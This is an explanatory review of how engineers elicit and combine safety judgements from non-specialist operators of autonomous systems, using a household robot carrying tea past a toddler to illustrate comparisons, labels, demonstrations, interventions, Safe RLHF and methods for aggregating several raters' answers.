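# Eliciting safety preferences from non-specialist operators of autonomous systems

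## What non-specialists are asked, and what makes an answer reliable

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own steps within a task, such as a robot that tidies a room, a car that drives itself or a software agent that books a trip. Its operator is the person who instructs or supervises it. More and more operators are non-specialists, who have no training in building such systems or in safety engineering. Engineers use what these operators call unsafe to train or limit the systems. A safety statement is anything an operator says or does that marks behaviour as safe or unsafe, including a sentence, a click, a ranking or a press of the stop button.

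Household robots have made asking non-specialists about safety a practical matter. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoids from the California company Figure completed 56 per cent of trials of whole household tasks, such as making a bed, in 30 homes new to them. Another company, 1X, has taken orders for its NEO robot at $20,000, with first deliveries planned for 2026, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. 1X expects owners to supervise the robot. Its guidance, which appears in TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*, tells them to "remain attentive during operation", especially around children, vulnerable people and pets.

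A robot of this kind might carry hot drinks from the kitchen to the living room, past a one-year-old who has just learned to walk. Its owner, the child's mother, would have to tell it what is unsafe. Burgess, Watt and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Technology and Research to Prevent Scald Injuries (the Cool Runnings Intervention)*, report that hot-drink scalds are the leading cause of childhood burns in developed countries, peak between 6 and 18 months of age, and usually happen at home with a parent or another adult looking on. Robots could also serve hot drinks outside family homes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoids handing coffee to frail residents of care homes in 2036.

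### States, actions and an unknown function

*Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019) studies how people who cannot program might set limits on an AI system, and its notation is simple enough to use for the robot. A state s is the situation at a given moment, including where the child is, whether she is moving, how full and hot the cup is, and whether it has a lid. An action a is something the robot could do next, such as walking straight on, going round the sofa, waiting or putting the cup down. The function C(s,a) returns true if and only if action a is safe in state s.

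Nobody can give the robot this function, and people can only supply evidence for an approximation, Ĉ(s,a). The robot takes only those actions for which Ĉ(s,a) is true. This makes Ĉ a constraint, a condition the robot must not break however much reward it would gain. For example, it must not brush past the child to make a delivery faster.

C applies to one action at a time, but some hazards depend on the order of events. The robot can safely put a cup of tea on a low table if it stays to guard it, and it can safely leave the room with the cup in hand, but if it puts the cup down and then leaves, a toddler can reach the tea. Either the state has to include some history or the judgement has to apply to a whole trace, the step-by-step record of what the robot did. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), a user marks each trace as acceptable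 or not, and a program infers a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. In the paper's robot example, every pickup must lead to a delivery before the next pickup.

### The forms a safety statement can take

The owner can express the same worry about the tea in at least six ways.

| Form | What the owner does | What remains open |
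|---|---|---|
| Absolute label | Watches a recording of one trip and marks it "unsafe" | Which part of the trip was at fault |
| Comparison | Watches two trips and marks the one round the sofa as safer | Whether either trip was safe |
| Written rule | Types "never carry an open cup within a metre of the child" | Situations she did not foresee |
| Demonstration | Steers the robot along the route she wants | Whether other routes are unsafe or merely not chosen |
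| Intervention | Presses "stop" as the robot nears the child | What her silence meant at other moments |
| Approval | Taps "yes" when her phone shows a request to cross the room | Whether she looked before she tapped |

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts such signals along nine dimensions, also using a household robot as an example. Two of its distinctions matter a good deal for safety. The first is whether a person has observed the behaviour or only imagines it. A label covers a trip that took place, whereas a rule covers situations nobody has seen yet, which makes it powerful but easy to get wrong. The second is who decides when feedback is given. If the system selects the trips for the owner to judge, its designers know how the sample was chosen, but if she comments when she likes, her statements cluster around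 whatever she happened to be watching. Metz and colleagues note that a designer can read silence as agreement, but an owner may also be silent because she wasn't watching.

Demonstrations and corrections also carry different assumptions about the person. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a demonstration as the best behaviour by the person's own inner standard, and a correction as a change Δξ to an observed path ξ that makes the new path, ξ + Δξ, preferable to the old one. Neither assumption implies that the behaviour is safe. For example, a mother who carries her own tea over the child's head every morning may well demonstrate the same path.

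Operators can state some preferences in advance, as standing rules for a whole class of actions. The Robot Report describes "no go" zones in the home that 1X's robot, NEO, will never enter. 1X presents these zones as a privacy feature, but an owner could also use one to keep the robot out of a play corner. Software agents get approval through permission prompts, which the user must answer before the agent continues.

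### Matters of fact and matters of tolerance

Calling an action "safe" involves judging how much risk it carries and how much risk is tolerable. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in July 2025. In the notation above, C(s,a) is true when R(s,a) ≤ τ, where R is the risk of the action and τ (tau) is the highest tolerable risk.

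Whether the cup will spill when the robot brakes is a question about R, which an engineer can answer by filling the cup with coloured water, running the trip a hundred times and counting the spills. How close to the child is too close is partly a question about τ, and repeated runs can't settle that part.

Specialists are better placed to judge R, because people learn little about it from everyday experience. Arshi, Sadeghi Bazargani and Mohammadi (2012), in *Burn Injury-Specific Home Safety Assessment*, surveyed 265 rural households in north-west Iran. They showed housewives eight pictures of pots on a five-burner stove and asked which arrangement was safest. Only 20 of 208 (9.6 per cent) chose correctly, which is no better than picking at random. Another 39 chose a low-risk arrangement, and the remaining 149 chose something worse, overlooking hazards such as pan handles within a child's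 reach.

Teaching people about a hazard helps somewhat. Burgess and colleagues recruited 498 Australian mothers of babies aged 5 to 12 months, a group similar to the robot's owner, and sent them burn-prevention messages through a phone app. Of the 244 who stayed to the end, about a third knew at the start that hot drinks were the main cause of childhood burns. Six months later, 59.5 per cent of the mothers given the full programme knew this, compared with 46.3 per cent of a group that received fewer messages. About half the mothers dropped out, and those who stayed were better educated, so the figures would probably be lower in the wider population.

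The specialist has no such advantage on τ. In the Iranian survey, parents thought on average that a girl could safely help to serve tea or hot food at 9.6 years and a boy at 12.3, although the hazard is the same for both. Part of this gap may reflect a belief about skill, which could be tested, but a good part is presumably custom about who serves the tea. A burns specialist could tell these parents how often children of each age spill, but not how many spills to accept in return for an early start in the kitchen. Safety in conversational software also involves both measurable harm and judgements that vary from person to person. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) calls the notion of safety ill-defined because what counts as safe language varies between cultures and between people, but adds that bad advice in an emergency often does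 measurable harm.

None of this gives the owner final authority over τ. ISO/IEC's definition refers to the values of society, and the person who would be burned is a child who has no say in her mother's answer. But specialists don't have all the facts either. The mother knows that her daughter runs to the hall when the doorbell rings, which no laboratory test of the robot would reveal.

The wording of a question can separate the two judgements or mix them. ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and they advise drafters to name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". By the same logic, it is better to ask a robot's owner "May the robot pass within a metre of your daughter with an open cup?" than "Is this trip safe?", provided somebody has already told the owner how often the cup spills.

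### Three tests of an answer

*Repeatability* means that a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Researchers call the rate at which this happens test-retest stability. A low rate usually points to guessing or inattention, but a person's circumstances may also have changed. For example, an owner who allowed a route in March may forbid it in June because their baby has started walking.

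*Correctness* applies only where a right answer exists. Researchers usually check it with gold questions, which have known answers and are mixed in with the others to detect careless or confused respondents. An owner who marks a trip as safe when the cup tips over is wrong, even if she gives the same answer every day for a year. How much such an error matters depends on the learning method. After each new label, Roy and Huang's program deletes every candidate rule that doesn't fit it. The right rule always survives if, as they assume, the user knows the intended rule and labels every trace correctly. A single accidental wrong label would delete the right rule permanently.

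*Fair representation* concerns whose answers count. The robot also walks past the other parent, a grandmother with a tremor, the cleaner, and a visiting one-year-old who cannot answer and needs someone to answer for her. ISO/IEC tell drafters to begin by identifying the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and anyone else the product affects.

Metz and colleagues point out that two different verdicts on the same behaviour can come from one person who wavers or from two people who disagree, which is why this last test is distinct from repeatability. Averaging is a reasonable way to handle wavering, but if one parent wants the robot to keep half a metre away and the other wants two metres, the average is a distance that neither of them chose.

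### Why a wrong "safe" usually costs more

If the owner wrongly marks an action as unsafe, the robot goes round the sofa and the tea arrives a little later. If she wrongly marks it as safe, the robot may do it, and may do it every morning. Mandel and colleagues therefore made precision their main measure. Precision is the share of actions marked safe that really are safe:

precision = (actions with Ĉ true and C true) / (all actions with Ĉ true)

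If an owner marks 100 trips as safe and 90 of them are, her precision is 90 per cent, but she has also approved ten dangerous trips.

An owner should be surer that an action is safe when wrongly permitting it would do more harm. Let q be the probability that an action is unsafe, H the loss from permitting an unsafe action and D the loss from forbidding a safe one. Permission has the lower expected loss only if qH < (1 − q)D, that is, if q < D/(D + H). If H is 99 times D, the owner should permit the action only when she is more than 99 per cent sure it is safe, so thinking it is "probably fine" is not enough.

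Anyone can reach high precision by permitting almost nothing, so Mandel and colleagues also count how many actions end up marked safe, as a secondary goal. Wrongly marking an action "unsafe" can sometimes be the more dangerous mistake. ISO/IEC caution against measures that reduce one risk but create another intolerable one. For example, if the owner forbids every movement near the child, the robot will stand still with the cup at the height of the child's hands. Precision also gives every wrong permission the same weight, whether it spills a few lukewarm drops or a full mug of tea, so severity needs separate attention.

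### Validation and verification

Suppose a mother's rule requires her robot to stay at least a metre from her child whenever the robot is holding an open cup. An engineer can prove that the robot never breaks this rule. But the robot can still put the cup on a low table two metres away and leave, and the child can then walk over to it. Even a correct proof that the robot follows the rule doesn't show that the rule expresses what the mother meant.

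Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system's behaviour meets the stated requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements match what the person wanted. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) point out in *STL* that simulation or mathematical proof can often handle verification, while validation depends on human judgement. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that "virtually all accidents involving software" come from unsafe requirements rather than faults in carrying them out. If she is even roughly right, most of the danger lies in mistakes in the requirements, which a proof cannot catch. People are not naturally good at validation. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, participants judged formal rules correctly about 65 per cent of the time.

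### The case for asking, and the case against

According to Mandel and colleagues, people who know both machine learning and the field in question usually write constraints by hand. These experts are scarce, and they may not share other people's values. The work is also slow and error-prone, and it takes time away from improving the system itself. Most homes will never have such an expert, yet Metz and colleagues note that even a well-trained household robot has to learn, in each new home, where things go and what the residents want it to avoid. Roy and Huang hold that people who could never write a formal rule may still be able to judge whether a given run was acceptable. Mandel and colleagues give the example that a person doesn't need to be a child psychologist to see that a band famous for explicit lyrics is wrong for a child's birthday party.

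However, an owner sees the route and the cup but not hazards such as a worn grip or the camera's blind spot. Watching closely also protects less than one might expect, since most hot-drink scalds already happen in front of an adult. ISO/IEC put safe design first, guards second and information for users last, and do not accept information as a substitute for the other two. Burgess and colleagues likewise found that few burn-prevention campaigns succeeded unless a law or a device, such as a valve that limits tap-water temperature, provided the protection. A tight lid on a cup works even when nobody is watching. This seems to me the strongest reason for designers to limit what they ask owners. Questions should cover the risks that remain after good design, not replace it.

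Answers can also be unreliable because people put in too little effort. Judging one trip after another is dull, and paid raters often hurry. In Mandel and colleagues' first trial with online workers, only 27 per cent of the "safe" marks were right. An owner has more at stake than a paid rater, but she may be distracted by looking after her child while she answers.

Lastly, a non-specialist cannot see the whole system. Writing a general rule requires understanding every state the robot could be in and everything it could do there, and Mandel and colleagues note that AI experts also find this very hard. The objection is therefore less a reason to avoid asking non-specialists than a reason not to ask anyone for a general rule without showing them what it would allow and block. For example, a mother who types "never within a metre of the child" has probably not considered that the rule would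 stop the robot from passing the child in a hallway eighty centimetres wide.

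## Theory: what comparisons, labels and interventions reveal

An owner who cannot foresee everything a written rule would block can still compare a robot's trips, label them, steer the robot herself or press stop. Engineers use these responses to learn a cost model, a function c that scores how unsafe a behaviour is, with scores at or below zero counted as safe. To do this, they need a theory of how people respond. The theory also shows how much engineers could learn from each kind of response, even with unlimited responses.

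### Comparisons give the order but not the line

Most work on comparisons uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, the chance that a person judges behaviour A less safe than behaviour B depends only on the difference between their costs:

P(A judged less safe than B) = σ(c(A) − c(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The chance that a person chooses the lower-cost option is 50 per cent when the costs are equal, 73 per cent when they differ by 1, 88 per cent when they differ by 2 and 95 per cent when they differ by 3. People therefore contradict themselves less often as the difference in cost grows.

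The owner's comparisons cannot identify the boundary between safe and unsafe, however many the owner makes. Adding the same number k to every cost doesn't change the difference between any two costs, since (c(A) + k) − (c(B) + k) = c(A) − c(B), so every comparison keeps the same probability.

Here are three trips with the tea, scored by two cost models that differ by k = 5:

| Trip | Lower costs | Higher costs |
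|---|---|---|
| Round the sofa | −1 | 4 |
| Close past the child | 1 | 6 |
| Over the child's head | 2 | 7 |

Both models predict an 88 per cent chance that the owner will call the trip past the child less safe than the trip round the sofa, and their other predictions also match. But the robot is allowed to go round the sofa under the lower penalties, and is not allowed to make any of these trips under the higher ones. An engineer could not find out which model is right by collecting more comparisons.

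The missing constant is the owner's tolerance, τ, which is the highest risk they will accept. If the cost of a trip is its risk minus this tolerance, c = R − τ, then τ cancels when one cost is subtracted from another. Two parents who agree about which trips are riskier will therefore give the same comparisons, even if one wants the robot to keep half a metre from the child and the other wants two metres. Detecting this difference requires asking each parent whether a single trip is acceptable.

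The model also assumes that people make mistakes in one particular pattern. If the owner is distracted, her answers drift towards a 50-50 split, and an engineer who fits the model will conclude that the trips are about equally safe. An owner who never wavered would reveal the order of the three trips but not how much safer she thinks one is than another, because the engineer estimates this from how often people contradict themselves.

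### What one label adds

Suppose the owner never makes mistakes and marks the trip round the sofa as safe. Her label rules out the higher costs, which put that trip at 4. It doesn't settle whether the other two trips are safe, because if each of the lower costs fell by 1, the trip past the child would score 0 and count as safe too. If she also marks the trip past the child as unsafe, the trip over the child's head must be unsafe as well, since it costs more, and all three trips are settled.

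Real people make mistakes, so engineers usually give labels a probability as well: P(A judged unsafe) = σ(c(A)). The owner would mark the trip round the sofa as safe 73 per cent of the time under the lower costs, but only 1.8 per cent of the time under the higher costs. One "safe" label therefore favours the lower costs by about 41 to 1. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, comparing the trip with an imaginary one whose cost is zero.

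Both calculations assume that the owner applies the same standard every time. If she is stricter after a bad night, an engineer who sees only her labels will think the robot has become more dangerous.

### Safe RLHF: collecting both kinds of answer

In 2023, researchers combined comparisons and labels to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. Their work built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a program learns a reward function from their comparisons, and training steers the model towards answers with a high reward.

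*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) argued that a single comparison makes raters judge too much at once. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. A rater who can only pick the "better" answer has to trade helpfulness against safety, and nobody can tell afterwards how she weighed them.

Their crowdworkers gave three judgements instead. They first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to the same question for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. This scheme came from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset by an overlapping team. Dai and colleagues added a cost model that learns from the labels and the harmlessness rankings together. For a pair in which people judged answer w more harmful than answer l,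 the model's error is

loss = −log σ(c(w) − c(l)) − log σ(s(w)·c(w)) − log σ(s(l)·c(l))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for an answer labelled safe. Training looks for costs that make this loss small on average. The part with the difference c(w) − c(l) comes from the comparison, and the rest comes from the labels.

Suppose the robot's owner labels the trip round the sofa safe and the trip past the child unsafe. The lower costs then give a loss of 0.75 and the higher costs a loss of 4.15. The comparison contributes 0.13 to both losses, so the difference between them comes entirely from the labels.

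Splitting the question also made raters agree more often. They agreed on helpfulness 69.0 per cent of the time and on safety 66.5 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. The gain was modest, and raters still disagreed about safety about a third of the time.

When Dai and colleagues relied on labels alone, using the output of a safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less. A likely reason is that a label does not show which of two unsafe answers is closer to acceptable, so a model that gives mostly unsafe answers gets little guidance on how to improve.

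Dai and colleagues aimed to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost c at or below zero for every answer. They could not enforce that limit on each answer, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety allowance. A penalty weight λ (lambda) rises while the average cost is too high and falls once it is low enough. After three rounds, the share of answers to the test questions that crowdworkers called harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent.

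A limit on the average cost is weak protection for a child, though. Nine trips at a cost of −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which would pass a limit of zero. The average is also sensitive to errors that a ranking hides. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that two sets of costs can rank every behaviour identically and still have different averages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that tighten the limit, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

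In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers applied 14 categories that researchers had defined, so the line at zero cost reflects the researchers' tolerance as the crowdworkers understood it. An owner who labels trips in her own living room without such a list applies her own tolerance.

### Staying safe during training

Safe RLHF aims to produce a system that is safe when training ends. During training, the system may exceed the cost limit, because λ rises only after the average cost has become too high. A household robot, for example, could spill tea while it is being trained. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore try to keep every version of a system within its limits, including versions run only so that people can judge them.

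Their method uses comparisons and labels for different purposes. A policy, which is a system's rule for choosing actions, has adjustable settings. For the robot, these might be its speed and its distance from the child. Each training step requires information about which way to change the settings and how much room remains before the limit.

The program uses comparisons to find which direction to change the settings. It nudges them in a random direction, runs the system with and without the nudge, and asks a group of people which run was safer and which was more helpful. If 60 per cent call the nudged run safer, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its safety score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Averaging such differences over many random nudges gives a gradient, the direction in which safety or helpfulness rises fastest. Comparisons cannot reveal the constant in the scores, but the gradient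 does not depend on it, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged.

Labels show by how much a run met or missed the limit. The program asks people whether a single run met the limit, and if 88 per cent say yes, the run cleared it by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The policy's safety margin is the average of this amount over many runs.

The program then maximises helpfulness plus a small multiple of the logarithm of each margin. The slope of log(margin) is 1/margin, so the push away from the limit grows tenfold as the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.1. To allow for noisy answers, the program uses a deliberately low estimate of the margin, and it keeps each step small enough to use up at most half of it.

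Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy the program runs stays strictly inside every limit. T is the number of updates, and δ is the chance of a bad estimate that the engineer accepts at each one. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The chance of each answer rises smoothly with the true difference or clearance, along a curve that the engineer knows, and people answer independently.
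- The program can run two policies with the same random numbers, so that the runs differ only where the policies choose differently.
- Training starts from a policy that already meets every limit with room to spare.
- A small change in the settings changes the policy's choices only slightly.
- Near a limit, some change in the settings improves every nearly broken constraint at once.

A robot could meet the starting condition by practising with an empty cup. Repeating a run is easy for a chatbot but hard in a living room, because a toddler won't move the same way twice. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, though, unmatched runs reduced helpfulness somewhat but did not reduce safety. The known curve is the hardest assumption to accept, because it requires everyone who answers to draw the line between safe and unsafe in the same place and to make errors around it at a known rate.

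The guarantee also covers only a policy's expected result, so a single trip can still go wrong. The labels have to be more accurate than the comparisons, because the program divides by the margin, which makes an error in the margin more damaging than an error in the gradient. But people may be less accurate when they give labels, which are absolute judgements. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) repeats a common view in robotics that people are better at relative judgements.

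Chen and colleagues tested their method only with simulated evaluators. In a small artificial problem with three constraints, it never broke a limit in 2,000 updates. An earlier method that adjusts a penalty, as Safe RLHF does, broke one in about two-thirds of its versions but came closer to the best possible reward. The results were similar when they trained eight settings of a language model. Their method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74 with no violations, while the earlier method reached 2.94 but exceeded the limit in 43.5 per cent of its versions.

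The theorem does not guarantee these clean records, because with δ at 0.05 and 2,000 updates, the bound 1 − Tδ is far below zero. The simulated evaluators also followed the assumed curve exactly, so the tests could not show what happens when people deviate from it. The language model settings imply about 157 million judgements per run, more than any household could supply. At ten seconds each, they would take one person about fifty years of continuous work. For now, the result shows that human answers can in principle keep training safe, and which kind of answer matters most.

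### Demonstrations: forbidden or merely unattractive

When an owner steers a robot around the sofa, her route is evidence of what she avoids, even if she says nothing about safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how programs infer constraints from such routes. The program starts with no constraints and finds the best route by a known reward, such as speed. If the owner took a different route, the program forbids the places on its own route that she never visited. It then finds the best remaining route and repeats these steps until its route matches hers.

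A demonstration is evidence of a safety constraint when the person gives something up to perform the task that way. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer that any path better by the demonstrator's own measure is unsafe, because the demonstrator would otherwise have taken it. Suppose the straight route takes 7 seconds, but the owner demonstrates a route round the sofa that takes 12. If she otherwise cares only about speed, something must forbid the straight route.

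But she may only dislike wheel marks on the rug. If that dislike outweighs a five-second delay, she will choose the same route as she would if crossing the rug were forbidden. If she still avoids the rug when crossing it would save a minute, any such dislike must outweigh a minute's delay, but no finite number of detours can prove that she forbids crossing. The difference matters when a task is urgent, because the robot may then cross a rug but must still not brush past a child.

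Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming that they already know the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second convention of looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. Learning the reward from the same demonstrations is not an easy alternative. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a demonstrator's reward becomes harder to identify when a safety constraint limits her choices.

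In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) note that methods for learning constraints from demonstrations tend to forbid too much, ruling out everything the demonstrator did not do. They propose collecting demonstrations of varied tasks, since some constraints hold across tasks. A kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Varied demonstrations also show what is allowed. If the owner carries laundry across the rug but never tea, the rug itself cannot be off limits.

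The newest methods still depend on knowing what the person wanted. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that learns from safe demonstrations alone. It learns how the robot moves, generates nearby paths that would have earned more reward, and treats these as evidence of what is forbidden. In the paper's main setting, this requires a known reward and a demonstrator whose path could not be improved by small, safe changes. Non-specialist operators will not always meet that standard, for example when a parent is steering with one hand and holding a baby.

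*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) argues that a constraint learned from even a perfect demonstrator describes the states in which failure has become inevitable, a larger set than the states in which failure has happened. For the robot, hitting the child is a failure, and that failure is already inevitable when the robot is too close to brake.

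Safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the set of failure states from the larger set of states from which failure is inevitable. A demonstrator who always avoids failure never enters a state in the larger set, because she would then fail. Conversely, anyone who avoids the larger set also avoids failure, because that set includes every failure state. Avoiding either set therefore allows the same best behaviour.

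A learned constraint is therefore specific to the machine it was learned on. If the old robot needed 30 centimetres to stop, the program learns to keep it at least that far from the child. That distance would be too small for a heavier robot that needs 60 centimetres, although the owner's wishes haven't changed.

### Interventions: what a stop and a silence mean

When the owner presses stop, something has bothered her, probably in the last few seconds. It is harder to interpret her not pressing it, because she may not be watching or may be about to react too late.

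Silence can be weak evidence that a pass was safe, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one in ten of a robot's passes is dangerous and its owner is watching 60 per cent of the time. While she watches, she stops 90 per cent of dangerous passes and 5 per cent of harmless ones. After a stop, the chance that the pass was dangerous rises from 10 to 67 per cent. After a silence, it falls only to 5 per cent. If the robot took each silence as approval, one in twenty of the passes it learned to treat as acceptable would be dangerous.

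The model of human intervention in *MILE* (2025) also includes the effort of intervening. If stopping the robot is difficult, people will do it only when they expect a much worse outcome otherwise. They also have to guess the robot's next move, because once they have seen it, it is too late to prevent. Two owners with the same tolerance could therefore have very different intervention records if one is holding a stop button and the other's phone is in the next room.

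Zhu and colleagues study supervisors who react late. Earlier work by Spencer and colleagues treated the moments just before an intervention as bad and the moments without one as good. When a supervisor reacts late, this method labels the wrong moments as bad. For example, someone who grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree teaches the car to avoid trees, but not to stay on the road.

Their alternative assumes that a supervisor adds up the costs she has seen over a recent period and steps in when the total passes a threshold α. An attentive supervisor has a low threshold and a distracted one has a high threshold. Suppose the owner's threshold is 2 on Saturday, when she is watching, and 6 on Sunday, when she is on the phone. If she stops a trip on Sunday and lets one pass on Saturday, the Sunday trip must have been worse, because its total was above 6 and the Saturday total was at most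 2. If she stops a trip on Saturday and lets one pass on Sunday, either trip could have been worse, because the Saturday total was above 2 and the Sunday total could have been anything up to 6.

This reasoning requires a rough estimate of how distracted the supervisor was each time. Zhu and colleagues ask her afterwards, assuming that people know in hindsight how late they reacted. Human experts in their driving simulations delayed without being prompted to. Some did not react in time, some waited to see whether the car would correct itself, and some took over too late to prevent a crash.

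The thresholds yield only comparisons between stretches of driving, so they again leave the constant undetermined. Zhu and colleagues set it by assuming that the expert's own actions have a penalty of zero. This assumption is reasonable for a skilled driver but would be a poor one for a mother who carries her own tea over her daughter's head.

An operator may stop a robot for reasons other than safety. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. People took over when the robot had stopped making progress or gone backwards over the preceding steps, even though its latest action was about as good as its actions at other times. Their corrections were also worse than the demonstrations they gave separately, so engineers should not copy a correction as if it were the ideal behaviour.

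Teegavarapu and colleagues measured progress towards finishing a task, not danger, and people may well react faster when a child is in the way. But if owners behave like these participants, they will stop a robot that hesitates in the doorway with a full cup but not one that moves quickly past the child. A program that learned safety from those stops would treat hesitation as the hazard. Asking "Was it dangerous, or just stuck?" after each stop would take the owner a second and remove much of the confusion.

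## Theory: combining the judgements of many people

The owner is rarely the only person with a view on how the robot should carry tea. If the child's father and grandmother also judge the same trips, an engineer has to combine everyone's answers into one rule. The method depends on whether people disagree about how risky a trip is or about how much risk is tolerable.

### Majority and veto when there is a right answer

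Suppose three people watch recordings of trips and say whether the cup would spill if the robot braked. Each misses 10 per cent of the unsafe trips and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones, and their errors are independent.

Under majority vote, the group misses an unsafe trip when at least two people miss it. Exactly two miss it with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, for a total of 2.8 per cent. By the same calculation, the group wrongly flags safe trips at the same rate. If any one person can veto a trip, the group misses an unsafe trip only when all three miss it, or 0.1 per cent of the time. But all three must then pass a safe trip, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the group blocks 27.1 per cent of safe trips.

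The choice between majority and veto depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If 100 trips in 1,000 are unsafe, switching from majority to veto stops 2.7 more unsafe trips on average and blocks about 219 more safe ones. The veto is therefore better only if a wrongly permitted trip does more than 81 times as much harm as a wrongly forbidden one. Scalding someone could easily be that much worse than bringing their tea late, but spilling a few lukewarm drops would not be.

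These figures change a good deal when people make the same mistakes. Suppose 5 per cent of unsafe trips involve a hazard that nobody can see in the recording, such as a worn grip, and 5 per cent of safe trips look alarming to everyone. If each person is still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall, their independent error rate on the remaining trips is about 5.3 per cent.

| Rule | Unsafe trips missed | Safe trips blocked |
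|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 10% | 10% |
| Majority, independent errors | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Veto, independent errors | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Majority, partly shared errors | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Veto, partly shared errors | 5.0% | 19.2% |

The veto now misses fifty times as many unsafe trips as before, and its break-even cost ratio rises from 81 to 162. More raters would not help much. Five independent raters voting by majority would miss only 0.9 per cent of unsafe trips, but people watching the same recording cannot detect the worn grip, however many of them there are. Adding a technician to inspect the gripper would help more than adding a fourth viewer.

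### Estimating each person's error rates

Engineers seldom know how often each rater is wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this without knowing the right answers. Their example was patients' medical records. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom and engagement, used the same procedure, which for the robot's trips would run as follows:

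1. Guess the true label of every trip from the raters' answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each rater missed an unsafe trip or flagged a safe one.
3. Work out the labels again, giving each answer the weight that its rater's error rates justify.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The weights in step 3 come from probability theory:

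odds that a trip is unsafe = prior odds × the product, over all raters, of P(rater's answer if unsafe) / P(rater's answer if safe)

Suppose half of all trips are unsafe. A careful rater who is wrong 10 per cent of the time flags a trip, which multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Two careless raters who are wrong 40 per cent of the time call it safe, and each divides the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds are then 4 to 1, an 80 per cent chance that the trip is unsafe, although the majority called it safe.

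Dawid and Skene's method can be substantially more accurate than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom were usually wrong. With five answers per item, majority vote recovered 87.3 per cent of the true labels, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 94.4 per cent. The advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points when mediocre raters replaced the two bad ones, and grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters made one kind of error more often than the other. Such uneven errors are likely in safety work, because a nervous rater flags too much and a hurried one flags too little.

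The method assumes that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this its key assumption. If all three viewers miss the worn grip, their agreement makes them look accurate, and the estimated error rates come out too low.

A bigger problem arises when raters have different standards. Suppose the parents and the grandmother label 100 trips, each applying their own standard without error. The robot stays more than two metres from everyone on 60 trips, passes between half a metre and two metres away on 20, and comes closer than half a metre on 20. The parents call only the 20 closest trips unsafe. The grandmother has a tremor and cannot step aside quickly, so she also calls the middle 20 unsafe.

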